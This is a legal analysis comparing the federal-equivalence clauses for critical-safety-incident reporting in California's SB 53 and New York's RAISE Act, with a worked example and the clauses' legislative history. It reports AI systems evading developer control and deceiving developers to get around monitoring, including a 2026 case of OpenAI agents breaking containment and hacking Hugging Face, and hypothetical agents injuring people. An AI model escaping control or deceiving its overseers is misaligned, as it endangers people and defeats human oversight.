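# Federal-equivalence clauses in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

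## The two laws and the incident-reporting duty

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems that take the most computing power to train. Both require developers of these models to report certain serious events, which the laws call "critical safety incidents", to a state agency. Each law also contains a federal-equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent to the state rule or stricter. The clause does not extend to foreign standards or to the law's other requirements.

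SB 53 is formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which some lawyers shorten to TFAIA. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats the amended act as the final version, with effect from 1 January 2027. The amending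 bill replaced the whole earlier article, so a description of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 may concern provisions that no longer exist.

Neither law specifies how safe a model must be. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and prescribes no particular safety standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the aim as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and government bodies checking the claims. The paper adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Incident reports differ from these disclosures because they start from something that happened rather than from a company's account of its own methods.

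### Whom the laws cover and what they require

GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a copy of the enacted California text, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, define the covered companies in almost the same words. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by modifying a model that began below it. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, so a system that only forecasts the weather would not count, however much computing power went into it.

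A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include a controlling parent company, so a laboratory with no sales of its own can still count as large. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there.

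The main duties are these:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with such basics as the model's intended uses, and a large one must add summaries of its risk assessments and of the part that outside evaluators played.
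- A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical, which is almost right. A framework must address the same ten topics under both laws, but New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each. Internal-use summaries are quarterly by default, but California lets the developer set a different schedule itself, while in New York the state must agree to it. Both small and large frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

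In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In New York, they will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives its full name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and reports that the office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027. The reporting form is much the same in both states and asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public may also file reports.

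### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of an incident rests on another one, that of catastrophic risk, which the two laws share. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. All of that harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing at least one of three things:

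- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a drop in a company's share value as a loss of property. The laws also exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

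A critical safety incident is then any one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine the model's output.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
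4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The amount of harm required varies widely across this list. If stolen weights or a loss of control is the cause, one injured person is enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold, because the risk would not otherwise seem to have materialised, though this is not explicit in either statute. Deception of the developer requires no harm, only the increase in risk.

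If an AI agent escapes its developer's control, enters a hospital's network and stops a drug pump, injuring one patient, the developer has to report it. A theft of model weights that causes no physical harm is not a reportable incident under either law, even if it is the most expensive theft in the company's history.

California's legislators narrowed the reporting duty this way late in the bill's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of changes that responded to the bill's opponents includes limiting some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which also covers a theft of model weights that leads to property damage. That definition helps identify which employees the chapter protects, but does not expand what a developer must report.

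In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that, in the state's view, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is not very surprising given the statute's wording. An unsupervised cyberattack is the sort of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but if it injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, the only category left is deception, which requires both deceit against the developer itself and a material rise in catastrophic risk. OpenAI responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI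 over the hack, which he attributed to a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### The deadlines and what starts each clock

Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The synopsis at the head of the Assembly committee's analysis instead puts the deadline within 15 days "of the incident".

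New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified reporting section, the clock can start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The section does not add "whichever comes first", but the reasonable-belief trigger would have very little effect on any other reading. The announcement from the office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried the bill, is consistent with this reading. It describes a duty to report any time developers reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

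A deadline's trigger can matter as much as its length. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's engineers find logs that give them good reason to think one of its models escaped control and caused an injury, and that an internal inquiry confirms this on 5 March. New York's report is due on 4 March, before the inquiry has finished. California's is due on 16 March if finding the logs counts as discovery, and on 20 March if only the confirmation does. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a developer could argue for the later date. New York's rule will sometimes force a company to report before it has all the facts, but both laws let it amend the report when it learns more. The difference also matters for the federal-equivalence clauses, because a federal rule requiring a report within ten days of discovery would be faster than California's and much slower than New York's.

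The two laws have the same rule for emergencies. A developer that finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to disclose it to an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction rather than Cal OES or the DFS office. This deadline applies only once one of the four kinds of critical safety incident has occurred, however urgent the situation looks. Both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" this rule but do not specify whether the emergency notice replaces the later report to the state office or is required in addition to it, so a cautious developer would file both.

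### Deemed compliance and preemption

Deemed compliance means that the law treats someone as having met a duty because they met a different, specified requirement. Both statutes contain a small example unrelated to federal law. A developer that includes the contents of its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card (the technical description that developers publish with a new model), counts as having complied with the transparency-report duty. The duty remains, and a developer may still publish a separate report.

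Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. Congress can preempt a state law expressly, or by implication where the state law conflicts with a federal one. The state law then stops applying to that extent, whether or not the developer wants it to. SB 53 preempts rules that California's cities and counties adopted on or after 1 January 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The federal-equivalence clauses, by contrast, are a form of deemed compliance. They leave the state's reporting law in force and let the developer choose how to satisfy it. A developer that never uses this option keeps reporting to the state under the ordinary rule.

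## How the clauses work, step by step

A developer can use the federal option only after the state agency has designated a federal standard and the developer has declared that it will follow that standard. After that, a breach of the federal standard is also a breach of state law until the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added California's clause to the Business and Professions Code as subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13. New York's clause is in subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 of the General Business Law, and most of its wording is identical to California's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls the clauses "interoperability provisions" and finds the same basic structure in both.

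### Designation by regulation

Cal OES "may adopt regulations designating one or more federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents", and the DFS office has the same power. The word "may" makes designation optional, so even if a federal rule matched the state's duty exactly, a developer would have no right to rely on it until the agency designated it. Neither clause gives developers a procedure for requesting a designation or sets a deadline for the agency to consider one. The agency must also make the designation by regulation, so a letter to one company or a notice on a website would not be enough.

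A federal document must meet several conditions before an agency can designate it. It must impose or state requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. Neither statute defines "substantially equivalent", so the agency must judge whether the federal requirements are close enough. The word "states" in "imposes or states" allows guidance documents to qualify, since they have no legal force and can only state standards, while laws and regulations impose requirements.

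The federal document "does not need to require" any report to the state. Without this provision, an agency could reasonably conclude that a federal rule that doesn't require reports to Cal OES is not equivalent to a state duty to inform Cal OES. Federal rules normally direct reports to a federal agency, so very few would qualify under that reading. The provision establishes that the recipient can differ, but does not address how far the deadline, the list of incidents or the contents of the report can differ.

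The document must also be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk", and any one of these aims is enough. A federal rule requiring all large companies to report serious network intrusions within 24 hours fails this condition if its purpose is to protect computer networks in general, even though it might reveal a theft of model weights much sooner than either state law would. The clauses do not specify whose intention counts or how the agency should establish it, but an agency would probably look at the purpose stated in the document. A federal rule on all serious AI accidents would presumably pass, since catastrophes are among the accidents it is meant to cover.

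An agency can designate several federal documents, but the conditions refer to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular, so each document apparently must meet every condition by itself. On this reading, Cal OES could not combine a federal rule on stolen weights with another on loss of control and designate them together if neither met every condition alone.

### The developer's declaration of intent

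A developer that wants to use a designated federal standard must declare its intent to the state agency. Otherwise, the designation changes nothing for that developer. The clauses do not prescribe a form or a minimum period, or give the agency power to refuse. Both small and large frontier developers can make the declaration. Since each company chooses for itself, two competitors could follow different reporting rules in the same state.

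Deemed compliance begins only "after" the declaration. A developer that files every federal report on time but never declares still owes California and New York their ordinary reports. A late declaration is unlikely to excuse a state deadline the developer has already missed, since the violation came first. Once made, the declaration stays in effect, so the developer does not need to repeat it for each incident. While it is in place, the developer cannot choose which rule to follow from one incident to the next.

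A declaration to Cal OES has no effect in New York, so a developer that wants the federal option in both states has to declare in each, and both agencies must have designated the standard. A developer that stays with the state rules must still follow federal law, because both statutes make their duties cumulative with duties under other laws. If a binding federal reporting rule existed and neither state had designated it, a developer covered by all three regimes would owe three reports on three timetables. With designations and declarations in both states, it would owe one federal report and, under a provision found only in New York's clause, a copy of it.

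Declaring may shorten a developer's deadline. If the federal standard allows 72 hours, as New York does, a developer that declares in California has three days to report instead of 15, but does not have to prepare a separate state report. In New York, its deadline stays the same. A company that expects slow internal investigations might sensibly declare in New York and stay with the ordinary rule in California.

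### Deemed compliance "to the extent" of federal compliance

After the declaration, the state deems the developer compliant "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, so the protection can be partial. Suppose a federal standard requires a first report within 72 hours and a full account within 30 days, and a developer files only the first report. The state would have good reason to treat that report as properly made and to hold only the missing account against the developer. Morrison Foerster paraphrases the statutory phrase as "so long as", which could suggest instead that one slip removes all the protection.

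The missing follow-up account would still violate state law, even though neither state's ordinary rule requires one. Under the next part of the clause, failing to meet the designated federal standard "shall constitute a violation" of the California chapter or the New York article. A developer that misses a strict federal deadline therefore violates California law even if it files with Cal OES on day 14, within the state's own deadline. Without this provision, the developer would only lose its deemed compliance and become subject to the state's own rule, which that filing would satisfy.

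The phrase "to the extent that" leaves a harder problem unsolved, because it measures the developer's conduct against the federal document without comparing that document to the state's rule. Cal OES might designate a federal rule that covers three of the four kinds of critical safety incident but omits deception of the developer. If a model then deceived its developer in a way that is reportable under SB 53, the developer would have nothing to report federally. It would be in full compliance with the federal rule and could argue that California must deem it compliant too. The state could answer that nobody complies with a reporting duty "by" following a rule that does not address the incident. The developer's reading is closer to the words, but SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to effectuate its purposes, which favours the state. Cal OES could avoid the dispute by declining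 to designate a rule with such a gap.

The breach provision is also broader than it needs to be. It covers failure to meet "the standards of" the designated document, and is not expressly limited to the standards on incident reporting. Suppose the document is a long federal guide to managing frontier AI risk, with one chapter on incidents and others on testing and security. A developer that opted in to simplify its incident reports could then face a claim that a lapse in its testing violates state law. A court might well reject that claim, because the clause as a whole concerns reporting. An agency could prevent such claims by designating only the chapter on incidents, if it reads its power to designate "documents" as including parts of them.

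### How voluntary guidance becomes enforceable

A guidance document is a federal agency's statement of what it thinks companies should do, and a company that ignores it ordinarily breaks no law. Under the clauses, such a document can become enforceable against a particular company, as follows:

1. A federal agency publishes guidance recommending that developers report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. No developer has to follow it.
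2. Cal OES designates the guidance by regulation. Developers still do not have to follow it, and those that prefer the ordinary 15-day rule can keep to it.
3. A developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the guidance. If it now reports an incident after 96 hours, it has violated California law.

The federal government could not penalise the developer for the late report, because the guidance is still voluntary at the federal level. California did not write the 72-hour standard but can enforce it. New York's clause has the same effect.

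The declaration exchanges one enforceable duty to report for another, so the developer is not volunteering for regulation it could otherwise avoid. It does take on the risk that the guidance is stricter than the state's rule or more loosely worded. Guidance often uses phrases such as "as promptly as practicable", which are meant for readers who are free to use their judgement. A developer that has declared its intent to follow such a phrase cannot be sure when it has broken it, and a state attorney general would have trouble proving that it had. Vague guidance is also a poor candidate for designation, because an agency would struggle to find that a standard with no fixed deadline is equivalent to one of 72 hours or 15 days.

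### How the arrangement ends

A developer can end its participation at any time, without giving a reason or advance notice, by declaring to the state agency that it revokes its intent. The ordinary reporting rule then applies to it again. Other developers that have declared their intent are unaffected.

Withdrawal should not erase an earlier breach, since the declaration was in force when the developer missed the federal standard. The drafting is a little loose, however. Deemed compliance lasts "until" the developer or the agency revokes, but the sentence on breach has no end date in either statute. Read literally, the statutes would keep a developer bound by the federal standard under state law even after it withdrew. Courts would almost certainly reject this reading, because the developer would still have to meet the federal standard without the benefit of deemed compliance.

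The agency can end the arrangement for everyone by revoking its regulation. Cal OES and the DFS office do not have to designate any document, but they must revoke a designation (the clauses use "shall") if the document stops meeting the conditions. Davis Polk (2026) makes the same point about New York, writing that DFS can only "promulgate and maintain" such regulations for standards that are equivalent or stricter. The clauses set no deadline for revocation and the designation does not lapse by itself, so deemed compliance continues until the agency acts, even if the federal standard has already become too weak.

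The obvious reason to revoke a designation is a change in the federal document. For example, a federal agency might rewrite its guidance to allow 30 days instead of 72 hours. The clauses do not specify whether a designation automatically covers later versions of a document, so the designating agency would do well to settle this in its regulation.

A change in the state's own law could have the same result. In September 2026, after several AI agents had broken out of their developers' control, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on changing the definition of a critical safety incident. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) specifies that the new definition should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On 18 November his office published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s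 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and the definition in SB 53 has not changed. If the legislature widened it, an unchanged federal standard based on the current four kinds of incident could stop being equivalent, and Cal OES would then have to revoke the designation.

### The two texts side by side

Most of the differences between the clauses come from what each treats as the state duty that the federal standard replaces.

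| | California, section 22757.13 | New York, section 1422 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may designate | Cal OES, by regulation | DFS office, by regulation |
| What the federal standard must match | The incident reporting that "this section" requires | The incident reporting that "subdivision three" requires |
| What the developer is deemed to comply with | "This section" | "Subdivision three" |
| Copies of federal reports | No duty to send any | To the DFS office, at the same time as the federal filing |
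| Breach of the federal standard | Violates the chapter | Violates the article |
| When the agency must revoke | When the document no longer meets the conditions | When the document no longer meets the conditions |

In both states, deemed compliance covers the ordinary report and the emergency notice. California's version applies to a whole section and New York's only to a subdivision, but this difference is mostly one of layout. Most of the ten subdivisions in California's section 22757.13 concern what the state does, such as setting up a reporting portal, reviewing reports and publishing annual summaries. Apart from the declaration, the only duties the section places on developers are in subdivision (c), which contains the 15-day deadline and the 24-hour emergency rule. Subdivision three of New York's section contains the corresponding 72-hour deadline and the same emergency rule.

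A large developer's duty to send the state its internal-use risk summaries is the one most likely to cause confusion. California puts this duty in a different section, 22757.12(d), so deemed compliance with "this section" does not affect it. New York puts it in subdivision two of section 1422, the same section as the equivalence clause. If New York had kept California's phrase, a developer that followed a federal incident-reporting standard could have claimed to be excused from its quarterly summaries too. New York's clause instead names subdivision three, so the duty to send summaries still applies, as it does in California.

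A cross-reference in the New York text is a small sign that the duty to send internal-use summaries moved during drafting. Subdivision six, which exempts the summaries from public records requests, describes them as summaries "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". That section is New York's counterpart to California's 22757.12, but it does not contain the duty. The cross-reference seems to be left over from California's arrangement.

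The choice of words could still matter. California's list of what the reporting form must include is part of "this section", so Cal OES could consider it when comparing a federal standard with California's own. New York's list is in subdivision one, outside the subdivision that a federal standard has to match. A federal form that left out the model's internal use might therefore pass more easily in New York.

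The DFS office also has a general rulemaking power, which SB 53 does not give to Cal OES. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to report information after a critical safety incident. If the office adopted such requirements separately from subdivision three, a developer using the federal standard would presumably still have to meet them.

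New York's copy rule is the one large difference between the clauses. Under subdivision 9(b)(iii), in the New York State Senate's codified text, a developer that uses the federal standard must send the DFS office copies of any incident reports that the standard requires, "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". State law creates this duty, so the federal standard does not have to mention New York. Because the duty is in subdivision nine, deemed compliance with subdivision three does not excuse a developer from it. California has no equivalent, so Cal OES might learn of an incident only if a federal agency or someone else passed the report on.

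### A worked example

The following example is hypothetical, since Davis Polk noted in its account of the final RAISE Act that no federal incident-reporting standard of this kind existed. In it, a federal agency issues a binding rule that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the agency. The rule defines those incidents exactly as the states do. Developers have 72 hours to report once they have facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the same 24-hour rule applies to emergencies.

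- **1 June 2027:** Regulations designating the federal rule take effect in both California and New York.
- **1 July 2027:** A large frontier developer that operates in both states declares to Cal OES and to the DFS office that it will follow the federal rule.
- **7 September 2027, 9 a.m.:** The developer's engineers find logs showing that one of its agents escaped control, entered a factory's network and restarted a machine, which injured a worker. The machine is now off and nobody is in danger, so the 24-hour rule does not apply.
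- **10 September 2027, 9 a.m.:** The federal deadline expires. New York's ordinary deadline would expire at the same moment.
- **22 September 2027:** California's ordinary deadline would expire, if finding the logs counts as discovering the incident.

**The developer reports on time.** It files the federal report at noon on 9 September. It owes California nothing further for this incident, so no report or copy is due to Cal OES on 22 September. It must send a copy of the federal report to New York's DFS office at the same time as it files the original. If it sends the copy a week later, it has violated New York law, even though it met the federal deadline with 21 hours to spare.

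**The developer reports late.** It files the federal report on 14 September, four days after the deadline, and sends New York a copy at the same time. This satisfies the copy rule, but the developer has still violated the RAISE Act by missing the federal deadline. It cannot rely on New York's ordinary rule instead, because that deadline has passed too. The attorney general could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if the developer has an earlier violation.

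In California the late federal report is also a violation of state law, but the ordinary state deadline is still eight days away. The developer should file a report with Cal OES by 22 September. It can no longer rely on deemed compliance for an incident it reported late, and if it files nothing, the attorney general can argue that it met neither the federal deadline nor California's rule. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

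It is less clear whether the developer could escape that penalty by filing with Cal OES in time. SB 53 penalises only some violations of the chapter. For incidents, it penalises a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13". The attorney general would argue that, after the declaration, the section required a federal report by 10 September. The developer would reply that it reported the incident to Cal OES within the 15 days that the section ordinarily allows. The attorney general probably has the better argument, because otherwise the breach provision would have little force where the federal standard is stricter than California's.

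Withdrawing from the arrangement would not help much. Suppose the developer notices on 12 September that it has missed the federal deadline, revokes its declaration to Cal OES that day, and files an ordinary California report on 20 September. That report is on time, but the 10 September violation occurred while the declaration was in force. In New York, both deadlines had passed before the developer withdrew.

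If the federal standard were voluntary guidance, the dates and the developer's obligations to the two states would be the same, but the federal government could not seek a penalty for the late report. If the developer were small, the late report would still violate both states' laws but would not carry a civil penalty. In every version, a large developer must still submit its internal-use summaries to both states.

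## Where the clauses came from and three views of their purpose

California's clause entered SB 53 through amendments dated 5 September 2025, eight days before the bill's final vote. New York's legislators adopted almost the same wording in March 2026, when they rewrote the RAISE Act based on California's text. The California record barely explains the clause, which leaves room for three views of the purpose of such clauses. The first is that they offer a route to a national standard without repealing state law. The second is that only federal preemption can make the rules uniform. The third is that equivalence must not lower protection, and that SB 53 itself sets too low a bar.

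### How the clause entered SB 53

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in its analysis of SB 53, Newsom accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress", but insisted that it be based on evidence. He then commissioned an expert working group, whose June 2025 report recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them too.

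The federal-equivalence clause first appeared in the 5 September text of SB 53, according to the successive versions on Digital Democracy, a legislative tracking site from the news organisation CalMatters. In the 2 September text, section 22757.13 ended at subdivision (f), and developers would have reported critical safety incidents to the Attorney General, with no option to follow a federal standard instead. The 5 September text moved the reports to Cal OES and added subdivisions (h) to (j), in the same words that Newsom later signed. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, also describes reports going to the Attorney General and mentions no federal alternative.

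The amendments also contained a second provision on federal alignment. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, after taking similar federal and international thresholds into account. The new text instead required the California Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes, and to align with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. This duty is firmer than the equivalence clause, which leaves designation optional, but it produces only recommendations.

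The same amendments changed what a federal standard has to match. The 2 September text required a report of any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and of a model first reaching a dangerous-capability threshold in the developer's own safety protocol. The new text dropped the threshold category and made such access reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, though it also extended the reporting duty from large developers to all frontier developers. A federal rule that left out thefts of weights that caused no death or injury would have been hard to call equivalent under the earlier list, but can qualify under the enacted one.

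Legislators had little time to discuss any of this. At a hearing on 11 September, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that the bill had to return to committee because the floor amendments were so extensive (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 the next day (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *Unfinished Business*, 2025), and the Senate agreed to the amendments 29–8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

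In its analysis for that hearing, the committee gave the clause one short paragraph and wrote that it "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". (The statute calls this critical safety incident reporting.) The committee also listed the changes that legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents, and the clause is not on the list. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the 5 September text does not mention the clause, and neither does the Senate's.

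The committee's paragraph is also a little misleading. It describes Cal OES as designating federal documents that comply with "this bill", suggesting that a federal document could substitute for the whole act, but the enacted clause compares only incident-reporting requirements. Anyone trying to decide what legislators meant by "substantially equivalent" will find almost no help in these analyses and will have to rely mainly on the text.

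### OpenAI's proposal and what the legislature left out

OpenAI had asked for something much broader on 11 August 2025, less than four weeks before the amendments, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with its state requirements if the developer signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

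OpenAI was well placed to use both options. It had just announced that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had committed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, on testing its models for capabilities that matter to national security. Lehane argued that recognition would spare companies from duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also argued that states should give developers a reason to work with national bodies, which can carry out tests that a state cannot because the tests need sensitive information and security expertise. The second argument is better because, if federal testing is voluntary, credit under state law could persuade a reluctant company to take part.

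The enacted clause shares the basic idea that compliance with an outside standard can count as compliance with state law. It differs from Lehane's proposal on almost everything else:

| | OpenAI's proposal | SB 53's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | The EU code and similar frameworks, or an agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents |
| What the developer does | Signs the framework or makes the agreement | Declares its intent, then meets the standard |
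| State duties covered | State requirements in general | Critical safety incident reporting |
| How good the standard must be | "Parallel" or "safety-oriented" | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Who checks | Not specified | Cal OES, by regulation |
| Breach of the outside standard | Not addressed | Violates state law |

Lehane's proposal could have excused a laboratory from all of SB 53's requirements if the laboratory agreed to give CAISI early access to its models for testing. Under the clause, that agreement wouldn't excuse the laboratory from any of them, because an agreement between one company and one agency isn't a law, regulation or guidance document, and an agreement about testing doesn't set a standard for reporting incidents.

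The legislature's 5 September amendments to SB 53 require a large developer's published framework to explain how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company that follows the EU code can discuss it in its framework, but must still meet every duty under SB 53.

It is unclear whether the letter led to the clause. The timing suggests it might have, but neither the legislature's analyses nor Newsom's signing message credits OpenAI with the idea. If legislators did work from the letter, they kept only its federal half, narrowed that to one duty and added a test of quality.

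### How the clause reached New York

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, almost three months before California's clause existed. That version had no federal-equivalence clause. According to the comparison in the California committee's analysis, the New York bill required developers to report incidents within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and set maximum penalties for breaking its transparency requirements at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The comparison lists several features that only SB 53 had, but doesn't mention federal equivalence in either bill.

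The March 2026 amendments replaced that version with an article modelled on SB 53 and took the federal-equivalence clause from it. But New York's drafters kept their own 72-hour deadline, which a federal standard now has to match, and added a requirement to send the state copies of federal reports.

New York also gave up a safety standard in the exchange. The June 2025 bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The amended act, like SB 53, sets no such standard. The two states' rules are now much more alike, mostly because New York moved towards California's weaker law.

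### A route to a national standard without repeal

Newsom gave the fullest official account of the clause's purpose in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025). He wrote that if national standards arrive that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", the state will have to align its rules with them so that businesses do not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He considered this already done for incident reporting, because SB 53 authorises a "compliance pathway". He asked the legislature to make any further changes needed later, while keeping the bill's "high bar". He therefore understood the clause as covering only incident reporting, and expected any alignment of the other duties to need new legislation.

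OpenAI welcomed the law on similar grounds, saying that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). It called harmonisation the most effective approach to AI safety. The statement does not name the clause, but little else in SB 53 fits the description. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company added the caveat "if implemented correctly", which is sensible because developers cannot use the clause until Cal OES designates a federal standard.

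Wiener seems to have had other priorities. His statement in the committee's analysis covers the bill's provisions on frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and public computing power, but does not mention the federal-equivalence clause. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, quotes him describing SB 53 as a transparency law that sets up "commonsense guardrails". Those remarks concern the law as a whole and do not support any particular view of the clause.

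The legal case for this view comes from Morrison Foerster, whose September 2026 alert makes two main points. The first, a practical one, is that once a suitable federal standard exists, a state agency can recognise it by regulation without the legislature having to amend the law. If both California and New York designated the standard, a developer could follow one timetable for each incident. Other states could copy the clause, which would produce something close to a national standard while the state laws remained in force.

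Keeping the state laws in force guards against a gap in reporting duties if a later administration withdraws a federal rule, an advantage the law firm does not mention but the text supports. If California had repealed its own reporting duty in favour of that rule, developers would have no duty to report until the legislature acted again. Under the clause, Cal OES would instead have to revoke its designation, and the 15-day rule would apply to everyone again.

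Morrison Foerster also describes the clauses as a possible "safety valve" that makes courts less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly preempted the state laws. If Congress creates a federal reporting system without mentioning state law, a developer might argue that the states' parallel requirements interfere with it. A state that has designated the federal rule can reply that it no longer requires a separate report from any developer that opts in. The firm adds that the clauses may influence whether Congress expressly preempts state laws, but it does not suggest that they could protect a state law if Congress did so.

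The safety valve does little if the agency never makes a designation, since developers would still owe the state its own reports. It is also weaker in New York, which requires a simultaneous copy even after designation. If Congress wanted reports about dangerous models to stay within one secure federal channel, that requirement would conflict with its aim. But a duty to file two reports creates little conflict in most cases, because a company can usually comply with both. The states may have a reasonable defence against implied preemption with or without the clauses.

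### Uniformity only through federal preemption

Many companies would rather have federal rules than state ones. In a post about Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) described a choice between clear national standards and a "patchwork of state rules" drawn from about 1,000 bills in state legislatures. OpenAI asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state regulation had impeded California's aerospace and technology industries. A critic quoted in Government Technology objected to SB 53 because "it sets a precedent for states, rather than the federal government". According to the United States Studies Centre, industry lobby groups still opposed the law after it passed, while OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support and warned about a patchwork.

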